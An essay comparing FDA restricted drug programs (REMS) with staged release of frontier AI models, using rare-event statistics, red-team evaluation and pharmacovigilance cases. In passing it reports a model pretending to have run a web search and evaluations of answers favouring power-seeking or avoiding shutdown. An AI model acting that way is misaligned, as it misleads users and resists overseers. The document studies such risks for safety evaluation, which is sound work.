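# Restricted Drug Distribution as a Model for the Staged Release of Dangerous AI Systems

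## How restricted drug distribution and staged AI release work

Restricted drug distribution limits a medicine to doctors, pharmacies and patients who have joined a safety program. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require such a program, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), for a drug that works but can cause serious harm. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now release some of their most capable models in a similar way. They first give a new model to a small number of organizations they have checked, and may widen access later. American drug companies have run restricted programs since about 1990, and AI developers have far less experience.

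### Why some drugs come with restrictions

Before a drug goes on sale, its manufacturer tests it in clinical trials, which together often enroll a few thousand patients. Trials of that size can show whether the drug works and reveal its common side effects, but they are too small to reveal rare ones. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. If 3,000 trial patients take the drug, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of them will suffer liver failure from it. Even then, one case would prove little, since people also develop liver failure for other reasons. If a million people later took the drug, about 100 of them would die from it. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and most end too early to catch harms that take years to develop.

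Doctors and regulators therefore learn some of a drug's risks only after it goes on sale. Other risks are clear from the start, and FDA considers the labeling (the official text on uses, doses and side effects) enough protection for most drugs, but not for a few. FDA could keep those few off the market, but a ban would deny them to every patient, including people whom nothing else has helped. In *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, Slatko (2015) explained to physicians FDA's position that REMS programs let it approve drugs whose risks would otherwise exceed their benefits.

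Restricting a drug makes most sense when someone can check, before or soon after each dose, for the conditions under which it causes harm. Slatko's examples include Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting antipsychotic injection. Some patients in trials had dangerous reactions around the time of the injection, so under the program, staff watch each patient afterward and treat any reaction immediately. Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug, can cause life-threatening reactions during an infusion. According to FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*, patients can receive it only in hospitals and infusion centers.

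### From clozapine to the 2007 law

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 for people with schizophrenia who had not improved on other drugs. Clozapine can wipe out the white blood cells that fight infection, and several countries had withdrawn or limited it after deaths in Finland in the 1970s. Regular blood counts usually reveal a drop in these cells in time to stop treatment. The manufacturer, Sandoz, therefore supplied the drug only to patients with a current blood test, a rule doctors came to call "no blood, no drug". It kept the results in a national registry of everyone taking clozapine.

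Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, and thousands of women who took it early in pregnancy had children with missing or shortened limbs. The FDA refused to approve it at the time, but in 1998 approved it for a painful skin complication of leprosy. *Thalomid PI*, the drug's prescribing information, warned that a single capsule taken during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. Only prescribers and pharmacists registered with the S.T.E.P.S. program could prescribe or dispense the drug, and patients had to agree to the program's conditions.

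FDA and the manufacturers had worked out these arrangements one drug at a time until 2007, when Congress gave the agency a general power to require them. *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (21 U.S.C. § 355-1) allows FDA to require a REMS when it finds one necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, either at approval or later, if new safety information emerges. FDA must consider, among other things, how many people are likely to use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much the drug helps, and how often the adverse events of concern occur in the same population without the drug. The manufacturer drafts the program and runs it once FDA approves it.

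A REMS can consist of nothing more than letters, websites and fact sheets. Of about 75 programs in place in late 2014, Slatko counted 36 of that kind. The other 39 also had what the statute calls elements to assure safe use, which are the strict part of the system. FDA may impose them only on an effective drug that it could not otherwise approve, or would otherwise withdraw, and only to reduce a specific serious risk that the labeling already lists. A program can combine any of six elements:

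- special training, experience or certification for prescribers;
- certification for pharmacies and others who dispense the drug;
- dispensing only in certain settings, such as hospitals;
- proof of safe conditions, such as a laboratory result, before dispensing;
- monitoring of each patient;
- enrollment of each patient in a registry.

The statute also limits the burden of these elements, which must be proportionate to the listed risk and must not unduly hinder access, especially for people with life-threatening diseases or people who live far from care. The manufacturer must assess the program after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, and FDA can order changes at any time. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook chapter for drug regulation professionals, quotes the view that this flexibility turned a yes-or-no decision about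 whether to allow a drug on the market into "more tiered, nuanced controls".

Restrictions often end. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard* shows more than 300 programs approved since 2008. In February 2024, an FDA official counted 67 active programs out of 312, so nearly four out of five were no longer in force (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts*). In June 2025, FDA ended the programs for a group of cancer treatments made from patients' own immune cells. According to AABB's *FDA Eliminates REMS for Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025), the agency's reason was that specialists now had established experience and guidelines for managing the side effects. FDA also continues to start new programs, and in August 2026 it approved iberdomide, a relative of thalidomide, under a REMS.

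### One prescription, from certification to dispensing

Lenalidomide, another relative of thalidomide, treats multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Its program is among the strictest. If a patient could become pregnant, her doctor must first be certified by the program, then enroll her and counsel her about birth defects and contraception. She needs more than one pregnancy test before treatment starts, one every week during the first month, and at least one a month after that.

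The doctor completes a survey for the program for each month's supply. If the answers are acceptable, the program issues an authorization number. If an answer raises a question, for example about a pregnancy test, the program flags the authorization, and treatment may have to wait until somebody resolves the question. The doctor writes the number and the patient's risk category on the prescription and sends it to a certified specialty pharmacy. According to the oncology organization NCODA (2026), Bristol-Myers Squibb, the manufacturer that runs the program, decides which pharmacies may dispense the drug.

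The pharmacy then makes its own checks, described in a guide for pharmacists from Lenalidomide REMS, written when an earlier owner, Celgene, ran the program. This patient's authorization is valid for only seven days from her last pregnancy test. A certified counselor goes through a checklist with her. The pharmacist contacts the program, enters the authorization number and the quantity and strength of the capsules, and receives a confirmation number that is required to dispense the drug and expires after 24 hours. The pharmacy can supply at most 28 days of capsules, and only if the patient has no more than seven days' worth left. Refills are not allowed, so the process repeats the next month. If the patient or pharmacist suspects a pregnancy, the pharmacy must report it to the program within 24 hours.

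Several parties can therefore stop a prescription. The doctor can decline to write it, the patient can decline the conditions, the program can withhold either number, and the pharmacist can refuse to hand over the drug. The manufacturer can also cut off a pharmacy that breaks the rules. FDA approves the rules but plays no part in individual prescriptions.

Most of the records, including surveys, authorizations and enrollments, go to the manufacturer's program rather than to FDA, and the manufacturer sends FDA periodic reports. FDA's *Supplement Approval*, a March 2023 letter to Bristol-Myers Squibb, lists what the reports must contain. The company must report the number of pregnancies and the outcome and root cause of each. It must also report how many prescribers, pharmacies and patients have joined, how many authorizations the program flagged, and how long patients waited as a result. The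 reports must also cover lapses, such as pharmacies bypassing the authorization system to fill prescriptions, and the findings of pharmacy audits. An April 2026 letter, also titled *Supplement Approval*, left these requirements unchanged.

This list is detailed, but nearly all of it comes from the company that sells the drug. To check it, an outsider needs another source, such as health insurers' billing records (claims data), which show what drugs and tests patients received whether or not the program recorded them.

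On November 23, 2026, FDA told the makers of thalidomide, lenalidomide and the related drug pomalidomide to loosen the checks in their programs. Doctors will be able to let some patients test for pregnancy at home, and patients will no longer fill in a survey before they start (OncLive, *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma*, 2026). Patients will still test as often as before, and pharmacies still cannot dispense the drugs without a confirmed negative result. The old rules apply until FDA approves the new ones.

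*Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* compared eleven programs for drugs that cause birth defects. Nine allowed dispensing only after a check for a negative pregnancy test. The other two did not prevent patients from receiving the drug without being tested.

### Staged release of AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer may fear that people will use it to attack computer systems or make weapons, or that it will cause unforeseen problems. Staged release means making the model available to successively larger groups instead of to everyone at once. It often begins with a limited preview for a small group of users whom the developer picks, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Vetted access means that the developer checks who users are and what they want the model for before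 giving them access. OpenAI and others run such programs. Developers usually add safeguards, which are technical measures that detect or block dangerous requests and answers.

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the danger of misuse. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full model in November. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane argued for "structured access", in which the developer keeps a model on its own computers and people use it only through an interface the developer controls.

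OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 mainly by model size. Anyone could download each published version and keep it, so OpenAI could not take it back. With structured access, every request passes through the developer's computers, much as every lenalidomide prescription passes through the manufacturer's program. The developer can record each use and refuse later requests.

### Detecting unknown harms and preventing known ones

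A restricted release can detect harms that nobody knew the product caused, and it can prevent harms that people already know about. *Putting the Pieces Together* (Robottom and Sammarco, 2024), a training session for drug companies by two FDA officials, classifies patient registries as surveillance, which helps FDA understand a risk. It classifies laboratory checks before dispensing as mitigation, which changes what doctors and patients do.

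To detect an unknown harm, a program needs enough users, a count of them, and a way to learn what happened to each. It needs the count to calculate how common a harm is, since ten cases of liver failure among a thousand patients is a much higher rate than ten among a million. To prevent a known harm, a program needs a correct understanding of how the harm occurs and a check that stops it, but it doesn't need to learn anything new about the product.

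Detecting an unknown harm means learning something new about the product itself. Doctors also use "detect" for finding a problem in a single patient, as when a blood count reveals that a clozapine patient's white cells are falling. That test is prevention, because doctors already knew that clozapine could do this and they test in order to stop the drug in time. The REMS statute defines an "unexpected serious risk" as one that the labeling does not list, or one that turns out to be more severe, more specific or more common than the labeling indicates. Discovering that a familiar side effect is ten times as frequent as anyone thought therefore also counts as detection.

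A program can be good at preventing harm but bad at measuring it, or the reverse. Caprelsa, a thyroid cancer drug, can disturb the heart's rhythm. According to a June 2013 list from FDA, pharmacies could dispense it only after verifying each time that the prescriber had enrolled in the program. That may keep the drug away from doctors who do not know the risk. But checking prescribers does not produce a list of patients, so it cannot be used to calculate the rate of any harm. The lenalidomide program does enroll every patient, but FDA's letter requires it to report only one health outcome, pregnancy. FDA would have to learn of any unknown harm from trials, other studies or the ordinary side-effect reports that companies file for all drugs. A registry with no check before dispensing could count every case of a new side effect without preventing any.

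Keeping a release small limits how many people a dangerous product can hurt, but it also makes a rare harm less likely to show up. With an AI model, the choice of users matters as much as their number. A developer that admits only organizations it trusts shuts out most of the people likely to misuse the model. This helps prevent harm, but it also means that a preview without incident is weak evidence about what would happen once those people had access.

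## How rare a harm a limited release can detect

Elementary probability is enough to calculate how rare a harm must be for a release of a given size to probably miss it. The calculation is the same for drugs and AI models.

### Zero events and the rule of three

Suppose a product harms each person who uses it with probability p, independently of what happens to anyone else. One person escapes harm with probability 1 − p, so n people all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

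1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 3,000, this gives the 26% in the earlier example of a drug that causes fatal liver failure. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of cases, and is close to 1 − e^(−np). The chance of seeing at least one case is 63% if the expected number is 1, and 95% if it is 3.

Statisticians also use the formula in reverse, to estimate how high the true rate p could be when n exposures have produced no event. They usually take the rate at which that result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate of liver failure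 in the earlier example.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credited the rule to the statistician Hanley and advised using it when n exceeds 30.

The rule also gives the size of release needed to find a harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, a company must follow 30,000 people. A single case rarely convinces anyone, and to have the same chance of seeing at least three, the company must follow about 63,000 people.

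The bound is a worst case, and it can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire when the figures are used in later calculations. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several bounds also compounds the pessimism. Suppose none of 3,000 patients suffered any of ten different harms. Adding the ten separate bounds gives a combined bound of 1 in 100, but applying the rule once to "any of the ten harms" gives 1 in 1,000.

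*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The public test set AdvBench has 520 prompts. A model that answers all of them harmlessly could still fail on as many as 0.57% of prompts of that kind. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would get through a set of 313 prompts without a failure 73% of the time.

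A clean result can still be strong evidence about common failures. On a test of 520 prompts, a model that fails on 1 prompt in 200 is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result as a model that fails on 1 in 100. If the rates are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to produce one, so the test barely distinguishes them.

All of this arithmetic requires n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the denominator or explains its rounding. For example, 0.0% could be four failures in 10,000 trials, rounded down.

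### What makes detection harder

**Background rates.** The formula treats one case as a detection, which is reasonable for a harm that almost never has another cause. Most harms have other causes. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 patients with some disease have a heart attack each year, and a new drug raises the number to 60. Among 10,000 treated patients, chance moves the yearly count by about seven in either direction (the square root of 50), so a count of 60 would not be clear evidence that the drug causes heart attacks.

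Researchers would need about 33,000 patients for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant excess of heart attacks, even if they knew the background rate exactly. If the drug were the only cause of heart attacks, 3,000 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Halving the extra risk roughly quadruples the number of patients needed when the background rate is high, rather than doubling it as it would with no background.

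AI failures, too, can look like problems that already occur for other reasons. If an AI agent deletes a company's files by mistake, the company may blame an employee or a faulty script.

A limited release can miss a harm that takes longer to appear than patients have been followed. Suppose 10,000 patients start a drug at an even pace over a year, and the drug causes a harm only after nine months of treatment. At the end of the year, only the 2,500 patients who started in the first three months have taken it for at least nine months. If none of them has been harmed, the n used in the rule of three should be at most 2,500. Delay is one reason trials nearly missed the brain infection caused by natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug.

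During a preview, an AI model might write code with a security flaw that attackers don't find until a year later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with software that predicts diagnoses. A hospital can't tell whether a prediction was right until it learns the true diagnosis, which often comes late or not at all.

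**Incomplete reporting.** If people notice and report only a share r of the cases, the rate of reported cases is rp, and the upper bound on p after no reports is 3/(rn). Suppose 30,000 patients take a drug and nobody reports a certain harm. The bound is 1 in 10,000 if doctors would have reported every case, but 1 in 1,000 if they would have reported only one in ten. Usually r is unknown, and it may be close to zero where nobody has set up a way to look for the harm. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA.

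Early users may differ from the later public, and the rule of three applies only to people like those in the sample. For a group that the sample leaves out, n is zero, so the rule gives no upper bound on the rate of harm. A trial of 3,000 men, for example, cannot show whether a drug causes birth defects when women take it during pregnancy.

Small differences in how users phrase a request can greatly change a language model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. For the most effective paraphrase, the chance was 19%. A preview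 whose users all write in a similar professional style could miss a failure that is common in other people's conversations.

### A hypothetical AI preview

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 200 organizations. Their 10,000 users make 60 million queries in a month, mostly through automated agents. The model has a dangerous flaw that shows up at random in 1 query in 10 million. The expected number of failures is 6, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−6), or 99.8%.

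A failure helps the developer only if someone recognizes and reports it. If that happens in 5% of cases, the expected number of reported failures is 0.3, and the chance of at least one report falls to about 26%. To raise the chance to 95%, the developer could make the preview ten times as large. Raising the reporting rate from 5% to 50% would have the same effect and would probably be cheaper.

The 99.8% also assumes that every query is an independent trial. If the flaw instead appears only with an unusual software setup that 1 organization in 1,000 has, the chance that any of the 200 organizations has that setup is only 18%, however many queries they make.

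Some harms require a malicious user. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 would use the model to attack a hospital's computers. If the preview's 10,000 users were picked at random from the public, the chance of including at least one such person would be 9.5%. But the developer vets its users, and if vetting keeps out nine of every ten such people, the chance falls to about 1%. If one does get in, the developer still has to notice the attack and connect it to the model.

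More time helps with the flaw but not with the attackers, because the same users make more queries without becoming more numerous:

| What the preview might reveal | Chance after one month | Chance after one year, same users |
|---|---|---|
| A failure of the model, if people report every case | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| A failure of the model, if people report 5% of cases | 26% | 97% |
| A malicious user, without vetting | 9.5% | 9.5% |
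| A malicious user, if vetting keeps out nine in ten | 1% | 1% |

If the developer later opened the model to 100 million people, about 1,000 of them would want to carry out an attack. A preview can therefore be far better at revealing the model's failures than at revealing misuse by the people it excludes. It may still reveal misuse by someone inside an approved organization or someone who has stolen an account.

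Developers can partly fill the gap by hiring experts to attack the model, and a skilled red team can be much more informative than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. An unsuccessful campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers in an ordinary test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. However, nobody knows these success rates for real campaigns. A successful campaign also shows only that an attack is possible, not how many people will attempt it.

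### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A prompt that gets a safe answer in a test counts as zero failures, but the same prompt might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries because a language model picks its words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, compares the idea in a piece of the same title to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down.

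For each test prompt, the researchers measured the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior being studied. They focused on the prompts with the highest probabilities, since much of the risk in a large deployment comes from unusually effective prompts. The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts will usually be greater than the highest among 1,000, and they tried to predict how much greater.

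Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, offers a way to forecast the worst of n prompts from a smaller test. Jones and colleagues converted each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S, the share of prompts that exceed a given score, falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the score at which S equals 1/n. That score is the forecast for the worst of n prompts, and reversing the conversion gives its elicitation probability.

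Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst prompt in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10^9 tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10^6 tries. The tenfold increase in prompts cuts the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 4 for the worst prompt in 10,000 (once in 10,000 tries) and about 2.7 for the worst in 100,000 (once in about 460 tries). A developer could therefore test 1,000 prompts, get no harmful answers, and still predict that a larger set would contain a fairly effective prompt it has not yet seen.

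To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast risks from small samples of these prompts and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

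They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

For most of the chemical and biological tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate this quickly. A developer would care about the probability of any harmful answer, which the researchers measured in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling at least 100 answers to each prompt. They predicted when the most effective prompt would work more than half the time, and were correct 75% of the time.

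These results extrapolate by a factor of at most 1,000, while popular models answer billions of prompts. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of test prompts can noticeably change the forecast. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not change tactics when the model refused.

### Measuring smaller probabilities

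Several groups have since found ways to measure, with fewer samples, how likely a given prompt is to produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They changed a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change in their estimate. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a case. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

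Their work also shows how much a test can miss by sampling one answer per prompt. When they sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rates of failures too rare to measure directly. The method starts with two versions of a model, from before and after training meant to make a failure rarer. It reverses the effect of the training and exaggerates the reversal until the failure is common enough to measure, then works back to the original rates. In one test, the model had to write code that compares passwords safely. It typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, which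 was too few attempts to measure its failure rate. With about 1,000 checked attempts, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the reference values.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, but only on models far smaller than today's frontier models. All three methods need access to a model's inner workings, which for most frontier models only the developer has. They also estimate the chance of a failure someone has already defined, so they cannot find kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

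It is also hard to find out what a rare failure would look like. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for producing realistic examples of rare behavior, using a billion answers from a very small model as a reference. No method was both accurate and efficient. Telling the model to misbehave took little computation, but the resulting examples differed from those it produced on its own. More accurate methods had to sample the model so many times that they saved little computation.

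### Predicting what users will ask

A developer that knows how a model responds to each prompt still needs to know which prompts people will send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The results varied greatly with how they generated the prompts, and they caution against reading the estimates as rates in actual use.

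*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the use of real conversations to forecast a new model's misbehavior. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies, then in real conversations after the new model's release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers settled the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

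Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They beat this assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging for a developer whose users stay much the same from one model to the next.

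Sample size still limited what Williams and colleagues could find. With about 700,000 sampled replies, they could expect to catch a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at least once in every 35,000 replies. This rate is higher than the 1 in about 230,000 given by the rule of three because they assumed that their audit might need ten examples to recognize something new, and they wanted only a small chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

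Forecasts can go badly wrong when the test lacks the most dangerous kinds of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested eleven models on prompts from real chatbot users that were marked as toxic in a public collection. They used the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model, even though the test prompts were a random sample of the same collection. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that this happens when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test, because the fitted line then describes only the other kinds.

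Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, retraining cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about 3 for one small model.

Jones and colleagues suggest collecting test prompts in a small beta test, and a limited preview could serve as one. But if the developer has vetted the users, few or none of the prompts will be malicious, and the forecast will probably be too low for malicious requests. The developer could add prompts from its red team, but it would then have to guess how closely they resemble real attackers' prompts and how often attackers will send them.

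## Case reports and monitored launches of new drugs

Doctors in routine practice have usually been the first to recognize a drug's unknown harms. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs*, traced how 18 important adverse reactions were discovered and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal reports. With thalidomide, for example, a physician noticed the same rare malformations in several of his patients' babies and linked them to the drug, at a time when no country systematically monitored new medicines.

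### Spontaneous reporting

After thalidomide, Britain set up a national system for collecting spontaneous reports, which are reports of suspected harm that come without a count of how many people took the drug. *The Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Crooks, 1977) describes the system. A doctor who suspected a reaction filled in a prepaid "yellow card". Medical staff reviewed the cards twice a week, entered them into a computer and sometimes sent a local doctor to investigate. If the cards showed a signal (a pattern suggesting a previously unknown harm), the safety committee could write to every doctor, ask the manufacturer to change its instructions or advise the government to withdraw the drug. The system cost little and could pick up a reaction to any drug anywhere in the country. The United States and the European Union now run similar systems.

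Most doctors who see a reaction do not report it. Crooks gives the example of 53 women who died of blood clots in 1966 while taking the contraceptive pill. Their family doctors knew they were taking it but reported only two of the deaths. In 1968 the national system received 8 reports for every 100,000 people, while Crombie (1975) found a rate of 34 per 100,000 in practices that recorded reactions for the Royal College of General Practitioners.

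A later review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Doctors often fail to report even dramatic reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, but its monitoring program received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

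Some doctors are too busy to report a suspected drug reaction, and others doubt their suspicions or can't tell which of a patient's drugs is responsible. They may find it easier to mention a problem in conversation. *Question of Balance* (Teeling Smith, 1980) cites a 1975 survey of British family doctors who saw drug company representatives, in which 37% said they had told a representative about a reaction and 18% said they had used a yellow card.

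Asking doctors to watch particular drugs has had a modest effect on reporting. The European Union keeps a list of medicines that need additional monitoring. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) compared reports on 11 drugs in the year before and the year after each joined the list. It found no immediate jump in reports for any drug, but a gradual rise afterward.

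Spontaneous reports are much better at revealing that a harm exists than at measuring it, because they don't give a rate on their own. Sales figures show roughly how many people took a drug, but the share of cases that doctors report is usually a guess. If doctors report 6% of cases, the true number is about 17 times the number reported, but if they report half, it is only twice that number. The share also changes when a drug is in the news, so reports can multiply even though the harm becomes no more common.

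### Clozapine in Finland

Clozapine went on sale in Europe in the early 1970s. In 1975 the Finnish authorities described eight cases of severe white blood cell loss (agranulocytosis) among about 2,000 patients. At the time, the estimated risk outside Finland was 0.027%, according to *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis*. At that rate, 2,000 patients would have produced about half a case, so eight were very unlikely to be due to chance. A fuller analysis found 17 patients with abnormally low counts among about 3,000. Ten of them had agranulocytosis, and seven of those died. *Second-generation antipsychotics and metabolic syndrome* puts the deaths at eight.

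It was unclear from the cases whether Finns were unusually vulnerable or other countries had missed most of their cases. American trials later supported the second explanation. According to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), 15 of the 1,743 Americans who took clozapine before its approval in 1989 developed agranulocytosis. That is nearly 0.9%, more than twice the Finnish rate and about 30 times the earlier estimate for other countries. Doctors running trials look harder for blood disorders, so some of the difference may come from cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

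No restricted program existed when the Finnish patients died. Doctors and health authorities found the harm through ordinary care, and the 1989 blood-test rule was a response to their findings. The Finnish authorities also knew roughly how many people were taking the drug, so they could tell that eight cases were far too many.

### Natalizumab and PML

The FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis in November 2004, based on one-year results from two trials. Three months later, its makers suspended sales and trials after two patients in SENTINEL, one of the two approval trials, developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that kills or disables many of those who get it (*Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*). A third case occurred in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease,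 a bowel disorder.

A handful of cases was enough because PML has few other causes. It mainly affects people whose immune systems are already badly weakened, for example by HIV or certain blood cancers.

The cases did not show how common PML was, since other patients might have had unrecognized early infections. Yousry and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, therefore evaluated 3,116 of the 3,417 people who had recently taken the drug in trials, using neurological examinations, brain scans and tests for the virus that causes PML. These patients had received an average of about 18 monthly doses. An expert panel reviewed 44 suspicious cases and confirmed no new cases of PML. Including the original three, the rate was 1 case per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8.

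The researchers could calculate a rate because the trials had a list of everyone who had taken the drug. But their estimate applied only to patients treated for about as long as those in the trials. After the drug returned to the market in 2006 and many patients took it for years, the worldwide rate rose to about 4 per 1,000, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*.

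As with clozapine, the danger was discovered before the restricted program began. The infection appeared in trials that were still running after approval, and the first estimate of its frequency came from their participants.

### Cancers after CAR-T therapy

CAR-T therapy was different because the United States already had a restricted program in place when the harm was discovered. To make the treatment, a laboratory takes a patient's T cells (a type of white blood cell), inserts a gene that makes them attack the patient's cancer, and returns them to the hospital for infusion. The new gene could land in a part of a cell's DNA that controls growth and turn the cell cancerous. Regulators had listed new cancers after treatment as a potential risk from the start, but did not know whether any would occur.

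On November 28, 2023, the FDA announced that it was investigating reports of T-cell cancers in patients treated with CAR T-cell therapy. It had 20 reports, and hospitals had by then given more than 30,000 commercial infusions, according to *Mechanisms and management of CAR T toxicity*. *The Current Landscape of Secondary Malignancies after CAR T-Cell Therapies* traces the reports to clinical trials and side-effect databases.

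The European Medicines Agency then reviewed every case it could find. *Secondary malignancy of T-cell origin after CAR T-cell therapy* (Berg, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 cases by April 11, 2024, 32 of them from outside clinical trials. Health professionals had reported all but one, which came from the medical literature. About 42,500 people had received the therapy, so the reporting rate was roughly 1 in 1,000. The number of patients was unusually certain because manufacturers make each dose for one named person.

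The number of cases was less certain. It had risen from 25 to 38 in less than four months, partly because the FDA's announcement had made doctors more alert. Berg and colleagues cite other studies whose findings ranged from 1 case among 449 patients to 3 among 11,345.

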